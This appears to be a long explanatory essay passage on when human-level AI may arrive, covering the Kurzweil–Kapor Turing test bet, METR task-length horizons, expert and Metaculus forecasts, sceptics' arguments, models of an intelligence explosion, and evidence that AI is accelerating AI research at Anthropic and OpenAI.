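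Kurzweil still predicts 2029, but now for harder achievements. In a June 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, he described human-level intelligence as matching the most skilled people in each field, though he said feats such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay might take a few more years. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as doing everything any human can do but better, to arrive at the same time. Cha, in *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것*, reports that he told a San Francisco conference AGI would definitely exist by 2029.

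These standards differ greatly in difficulty. To pass for human, a machine only has to imitate one ordinary person. To match the best specialist in every field, it has to do what no single person can, and to do any job it also needs a body. In 1999 it was reasonable to expect a machine to meet all of these standards together, because a judge in a Turing test can ask about anything. Language models have since shown that a machine can do well by one standard and fail another. A chatbot can know far more law and chemistry than any judge and still be recognized as a machine because it knows too much.

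### The Turing test and the Kapor bet

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, who both claim to be human, and decides which is which. Turing left most details open, but he predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would guess wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes.

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 for charity on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet against it. He argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine could not convincingly fake. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

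1. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know.
2. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two foils.

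The ranking makes the test stricter than it appears. If the judges could not tell the computer from a person and ranked everyone at random, the computer would still fail this part about a third of the time. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee may have to decide.

Kurzweil has already rejected one claim that a program had passed the Turing test. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

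### A machine that passed for human

The best evidence so far comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. In each of the 1,023 games they analysed, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.

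Some systems received only brief instructions to appear human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human. A system that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
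| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators thus picked GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than they picked the real person. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not just guessing. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which interrogators talked to only one partner. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. The newer design is harder for the machine because interrogators compare it directly with a real person.

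GPT-4.5 comfortably beat Turing's prediction, but its result would not satisfy the bet. The typical game consisted of eight messages, and most interrogators made small talk. The most successful interrogators said something strange or tried known tricks for derailing a language model, and the bet's judges would have two hours to do the same. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being detected in any five minutes. It would pass a five-minute game 90% of the time, but it would pass a two-hour game, which is 24 such periods, only 8% of the time.

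Later models may well last longer than GPT-4.5 would. Barnett (2020) posted the bet as a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 its users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The bet stays open until the end of 2029.

### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. This gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate, which a pass or fail in a Turing test does not. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called the time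 horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it times the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. The AI system then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

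chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR found a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

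The original measurements showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. METR (2026) then enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. On the larger set, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or just over four months, compared with every 165 days on the original set.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. To find the length at which a system fails half the time, it needs enough long tasks that the system fails, and the set has no tasks longer than 30 hours. For the best systems, the 50% point therefore depends heavily on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) showed how much by changing the analysis for Opus 4.6:

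- Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up lowered its horizon from 12 hours to about 7.
- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered it to 9 hours. Better performance produced a lower score, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks.
- The task lengths are also uncertain. About 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks.

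METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. At a doubling time of four months, an error that large moves a forecast by only four months, so it matters much more for comparing two models than for predicting when models will reach a distant threshold.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

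### When would AI complete a month's work?

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The extrapolation formula for exponential growth gives the date when the horizon will reach that length. The table starts from several measurements, including the four-hour 80% horizon that the writer Ramez Naam gives for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at four months per doubling | Date at seven months per doubling |
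|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success: Opus 4.6, 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 50% success: GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, September 2026 | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80% success: Opus 4.6, just over an hour, February 2026 | About 7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 80% success: Mythos Preview, 4 hours, early 2026 | 5.4 | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |

At 50% success, every date falls before the middle of 2028. The shorter doubling time also looks more realistic, since going from 12 hours to about 40 in seven months means doubling roughly every four months. However, the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The dates could come sooner if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility, with much of the evidence redacted.

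Few employers would accept a 50% chance of failure on a month of work. Requiring 80% success delays the date by about a year at the faster rate and by one to two years at the slower one. One project in five would still fail, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks and would be very sensitive to any faulty ones.

### What the tasks leave out

METR chooses tasks that a newcomer can understand from the instructions and that a computer can usually mark automatically. Most jobs are messier because they depend on knowledge of a particular company, on other people, and on goals that nobody has fully written down. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

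OpenAI has published figures for its own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed tasks without help:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time is about five months, close to METR's, but the October horizon is far below the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because each month has only two points, the minimum needed to fit the curve. It suggests that agents are quickly getting better at hard tasks while still failing many short ones. Success also depends on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs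 but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

Naam reaches similar task lengths for 80% success, about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks) and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR times professionals who are new to each task, while someone who knows the project might need as little as a tenth of the time, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company.

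A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, applying the benchmark's doubling time to real work produces an error that grows every year. However, researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

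Judgment is another weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but training them to choose a promising research question is much harder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly says that OpenAI's model of November 2026 solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

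METR's tasks also involve no physical work. AI could reach a one-month horizon in software while robots still could not cook or repair a pipe for an hour. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a single trend cannot show when a machine will be able to do "any job".

### Other forecasts and what they count as success

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the next century. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) forecast a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, meaning an AI that can do the coding work of the best engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and more cheaply. The group has since revised its forecasts. Naam notes that the original version forecast that AI would complete coding tasks lasting months by late 2026, much longer than the tasks lasting a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

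Metaculus has several questions on the subject. In one, a "weakly general" AI has to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. A stricter question requires a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, expert-level answers, programming skill, and a robot that can assemble a model car. In July 2026, forecasters predicted August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second.

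In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Together, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

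AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 scenario | AI surpasses the best coders | March 2027 |
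| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI passes a long Turing test against informed judges | May 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes harder tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms leading professionals in all desk jobs | 2050 for experts, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
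| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence of how much wording affects the forecasts. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' date for occupations was 69 years later than their date for tasks. People who imagine one task after another probably see fewer obstacles than people who imagine replacing a surgeon or a judge. This is a good reason not to treat either date as precise.

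The Metaculus forecast for the harder list of tests is four years later than the one for the shorter list. How Kurzweil's forecast compares with others also depends on how human-level AI is defined. His date of 2029 is almost exactly when Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to pass a long Turing test, but it is about two decades earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's date for an AI that matches top experts in every field.

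People can disagree about whether a particular system counts as AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model that created AGI. It had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, using software that OpenAI had designed to manage its work, but 62.7% with neutral software available to every developer. The foundation that runs the benchmark said that solving it would not prove AGI, because its closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of real problems.

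### The sceptics, and the panels' record

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models mostly recombine patterns from their training data, so they fail unpredictably in situations the data does not cover. In his view, making them larger will not fix this, and reliable AI will need explicit reasoning and models of the world. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He proposed five tests, of which an AI would have to pass at least three:

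- follow a film and explain what is happening
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

These are useful tests because Marcus fixed them in advance. Four of them need no robot, so an AI could win without passing the cooking test. The failures of OpenAI's agents on short tasks support his point about reliability. But his broader claim, also from 2022, that deep learning was "hitting a wall" came just before several years of very rapid progress. He can reply that recent systems run code and use other tools, which is closer to the hybrid design he recommended.

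Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text is the wrong starting point. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated in a 2024 interview that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. At that rate, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through sight, some 50 times the text then used to train a large language model. He concludes that AI has to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

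The comparison shows how little of human experience reaches a model through text, but bytes are a poor measure of how much anyone learns. One second of video looks much like the next, and people who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence without any visual data. LeCun answers that this repetition allows a system to learn to predict. His argument is strongest for physical skills, so it counts more against forecasts of a machine that can do any job than against forecasts of one that passes a Turing test.

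Sceptical forecasts have a poor record on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts about future progress on three AI benchmarks and about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, and the AI experts gave them 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that score in July 2025. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task also moved earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

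This is a good reason to expect the panels' dates for further benchmarks to be too late, but a weaker reason to move their dates for whole occupations earlier by the same amount. Benchmarks measure the kind of work that developers can most easily train AI to do, so an AI that wins a mathematics medal ten years earlier than forecast may still be unable to run a small office.

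## Whether research that improves research speeds up or slows down

Transhumanists care about the date of human-level AI largely because they expect it to speed up research. Machines that can do research as well as people could work on building better machines, which would do research faster still. A molecular assembler that human scientists would need a century to develop might then take only a few years. But researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, so progress speeds up only if the machines improve faster than the problems get harder.

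### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument assumes that people will build a machine better than themselves at all intellectual work, and that designing machines is intellectual work. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But these premises only show that each machine can design a better successor, and an explosion also requires the improvements to come quickly. If each improvement takes twice as long as the one before, the machines keep getting better forever without an explosion.

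Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that progress would speed up. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something. Machines would run the same kind of simulation faster still. Vinge therefore expected that developments people had thought were a million years away, if they ever happened, would probably happen in the next century. However, the step from evolution to human thought is a single example, and it doesn't show how large the next step would be. Running an experiment also takes longer than imagining one, which may limit how much faster thinking speeds up research.

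Vinge based his date mainly on the growth of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He said he could be wrong if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, because computers might then be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, engineers would fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and hardware would level off in the early 2000s. Hardware did not level off, so this sign that he was wrong never appeared.

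The argument uses a date for human-level AI to estimate when other technologies will arrive, by applying a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI arrives in 2030, and another technology still needs 100 years of research at the old pace. That technology arrives in 2031 if AI makes research 100 times as fast, but in 2080 if AI only doubles the pace. Forecasters have put a great deal of work into the date of AI and much less into the multiplier, which matters just as much to the argument.

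The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* assumes that some 30,000 people study how minds work, and that together they improve their models as fast as chips improve under Moore's law. Adding one human-level machine to that workforce would hardly change the pace. The machine would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. Its owner could copy it, and 30,000 copies would double the workforce, but every copy needs a computer to run on, so the speedup depends on the supply of hardware as well as on how clever the machine is.

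### When feedback speeds research up

The disagreement is largely about the value of a number called the return to research, or r. It is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input (all research effort so far) doubles once. Output might be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how little computation a program needs to reach a given result.

With a constant number of human researchers, cumulative input grows by the same amount every year. Each doubling of it takes longer than the last, so progress slows down whatever the value of r. It can speed up only if the effort grows too, for example because machines supply it. Suppose that doubling output also doubles the machines' research speed. Each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the machines now work twice as fast, so

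time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last and about 0.89 times as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes a little under 11, and even an unlimited number of doublings would take about nine years in total. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the last and about 1.35 times as long.

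| Doublings | Growth in output | Total time at r = 1.2 | At r = 1 | At r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 4.0 years | 5 years | 9.9 years |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 8.3 years | 20 years | about 1,100 years |
| Unlimited | Infinite | 9.2 years | Never | Never |

All three cases begin with the same 12-month doubling, so nobody could identify the case from that doubling alone. Estimates of r are also far too imprecise to choose between the cases. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 as their central estimate.

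The growth at r = 1.2 is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve, so the model must stop applying at some point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes how research gets harder as a given approach nears its limits, which would slow the growth. A period of self-amplifying progress can therefore end by itself, although a new kind of AI system might start another.

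The second is delay, since a discovery speeds up research only after developers have built it into the next system. Burtsev uses a reproduction number R, similar to an epidemic's, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. But even with unlimited research speed, they cannot double faster than once every (ln 2 ÷ ln R) cycles. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, doubling takes at least about 23 months.

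Burtsev points out that progress can be very fast without self-amplification, just because a company buys more computers and hires more people. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes the debate harder to follow. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, which has existed for years, while others require growth faster than exponential or no human involvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. They keep "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a stronger claim than Good's. Tom Cunningham, an economist at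 METR, had earlier collected the competing terms and wrote in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that nobody reused most of them.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence for slowing is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided the growth rate of a product or industry by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

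Bloom and colleagues' most striking example is Moore's law. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The steady curve that Kurzweil and Moravec extrapolated therefore depended on a rapidly growing workforce. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41.

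This is strong evidence that progress would slow if the number of researchers stopped growing, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of around five. If research effort on chips had doubled every time density doubled, progress would have accelerated, even with ideas getting harder to find. For the whole American economy, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about a third. So the study suggests that feedback would speed up progress if the machines improve something like chips, but that progress would slow despite feedback if they improve something like the whole economy.

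Even the figure for chips is less encouraging than it looks. Chip research needs factories, instruments and people as well as computers, so doubling the number of transistors doesn't double the amount of research. The calculation for AI software has a similar problem, because better software doesn't provide more computers for experiments.

The physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure the output of research directly. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he counted about 7,200 innovations listed in a history of science and technology and divided each decade's total by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873, and American patents per person peaked in 1915. He expected the rate of innovation to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

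Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of innovations was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where people who compile histories don't notice it. Both objections are fair, though Kurzweil's applies almost as well to his own chart of milestones. Huebner's result also depends heavily on dividing by population. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the rate per person could fall by three-quarters without the total number of innovations falling. His result is some evidence that the average person contributes less, but little evidence on whether technology as a whole is slowing.

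In a much larger study, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed citations to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. If later authors cite a paper without citing the work it was based on, the paper has probably replaced that work and scores close to +1. If they cite both, it has probably extended the earlier work and scores closer to −1. The average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell because researchers published many more of the less disruptive ones.

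Some of the fall may come from faulty data. A paper with no recorded references gets the top score if anyone cites it, because the database lists no earlier work that the citing papers could also cite. In a 2024 critique, Vincent Holst and colleagues found many such papers in the databases, often because their reference lists were missing. These papers were much more common in the early decades, and most of the decline disappeared when Holst and colleagues removed them. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline survives when they control for these papers, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. A citation score also can't be converted into a value of r, because it measures how papers relate to one another. The study by Bloom and colleagues is better evidence because its outputs, such as bushels of corn and transistors on a chip, mean the same thing in every decade.

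### The long record of economic growth

Another approach is to look at world output over thousands of years. If larger and richer populations produce more ideas, and more ideas make people richer, the economy is itself a feedback loop.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three modes of growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every six years under industry, so each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. He concluded that this pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode could appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

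The word "weakly" matters because Hanson had only two transitions to generalise from, and his method doesn't identify what would cause a third. He thought AI or brain emulation might cause it, but the data would look the same if industry were the last growth mode.

David Roodman reached a more definite date in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He fitted a curve to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise as output rises, but random shocks push it up or down, so the model gives a range of futures. In the median future, output becomes infinite in 2047.

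Roodman's date is close to Kurzweil's 2045 but doesn't confirm it. The calculation has much the same weakness as von Foerster's. The curve requires the growth rate to keep rising, but world growth has mostly been slower since about 1970 than in the two decades before. Roodman didn't believe output would become infinite either. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and that explosion and collapse both deserve more attention than steady growth.

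The early data are also very poor. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so economic historians estimate it from guesses about population and living standards. Only a smooth acceleration in growth would support a curve like Roodman's, and Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such data can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly for millennia or jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution.

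In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked in recent data for signs that information technology is taking over the economy. Suppose it makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is then 3.4%, and it stays there for as long as information technology's share stays at 5%, but it rises to 16% if that share reaches half. Nordhaus therefore considered the key question to be how easily information can replace other things, such as labour, land and conventional machines.

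Nordhaus proposed several tests for an approaching singularity, including whether productivity is accelerating and whether capital receives a growing share of income. Most came out negative. The shares of capital in income and of information technology in the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that he put a singularity roughly a century away or later. His data predate the recent boom in AI, and such trends would not reveal an abrupt change until it had begun. But anyone can repeat his tests each year with official statistics, which is an advantage over the longer curves.

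### Between discovery and use

Nordhaus's question about substitution is close to an older one about demand. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, a 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near* that he reposted in October 2026, the economist John Quiggin argues that rapid progress in computing has existed alongside very slow progress elsewhere (Quiggin, 2026). He could have downloaded shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of this one took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring one to his great-grandfather. He adds that Americans spent more time driving to work and the shops than a generation earlier, and that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill.

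Quiggin's examples are two decades old, and the one about medicine predates mRNA vaccines, but his point about transport still holds. His opponents say that progress in computing will eventually make the slow sectors irrelevant, since people who can upload themselves and travel as data won't need faster cars. But this assumes that brain emulation will arrive, which is part of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

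A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin added an introduction about the price elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same total. At 1.5 they spend about 41% more, and at 0.5 about 29% less. Quiggin says the elasticity has stayed so close to 1 for decades that computing's share of the economy has hardly changed. Kurzweil's law requires an elasticity above 1, because it assumes that spending on computing keeps rising as the price falls.

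Quiggin expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others unchanged. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible but says no one can be sure.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why even very capable AI might spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, which usually takes longest. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, because owners first had to rebuild them around small electric motors instead of one central steam engine. Regulators also slow adoption where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative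 AI, though it assisted with no more than 3.5% of all working hours.

Bottlenecks like these limit the multiplier. If 30% of the time needed to develop a drug goes on trials that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would make the whole process only 3.3 times faster. Superintelligent machines might find ways to shorten the trials, for example by simulating the body, but they would need a lot of biological data before anyone could trust the simulation.

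Adoption can be fast once it starts. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. Businesses ignored these technologies until they were good enough to be worth buying, then quickly became much more productive. Smoothly improving AI could therefore cause a series of sudden local changes, which would make economic growth an unreliable guide to how fast AI is improving.

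The argument from slow adoption is much weaker inside AI companies. Their staff use new models before anyone else, need no regulator's permission to write code with them, and have a strong incentive to change how they work. A feedback loop in AI research could therefore run quickly while hospitals and factories change slowly.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research

In early 2025, METR timed experienced open-source developers on tasks with and without AI, and found that they took 19% longer with it. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less (METR, 2026). METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the later study may have missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

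Self-reported gains are larger. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them three times as fast. The early experiment gives reason to discount these answers, because the developers in it mistakenly believed that AI had made them faster.

Anthropic has reported that its engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. METR (2026) calculated how much this could increase a researcher's total output. If coding took up half of the researcher's time before AI, a standard economic formula gives an increase by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Other formulas also gave factors above two. But these calculations assume that each line of code is as useful as before, and engineers who can produce code with almost no effort probably write a lot that they would not have bothered with earlier.

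In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings made by its own models. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The company also wants to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies' claims are self-reported, and OpenAI's agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

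#### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most important outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate is that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast.

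METR based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index's growth rate rose 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. On a simple reading, this means AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

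In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, it would be unsurprising for the company as a whole to speed up only twofold, because employees still have to wait for experiments and for each other.

The estimate matters partly because Anthropic had set itself a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company said in its August risk report that it had not reached this threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Both statements may have been correct when made, since METR's figure is for October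 and includes three unreleased models. Estimates in Anthropic's own technical reports had also risen, from at least 1.5 times in September to 1.7 times for the later Haiku 5.5.

The figure of two is uncertain because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate of 80%. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say exactly how much. METR had criticised Anthropic before, judging in May that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about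 AI research, partly because of a weak staff survey (METR, 2026).

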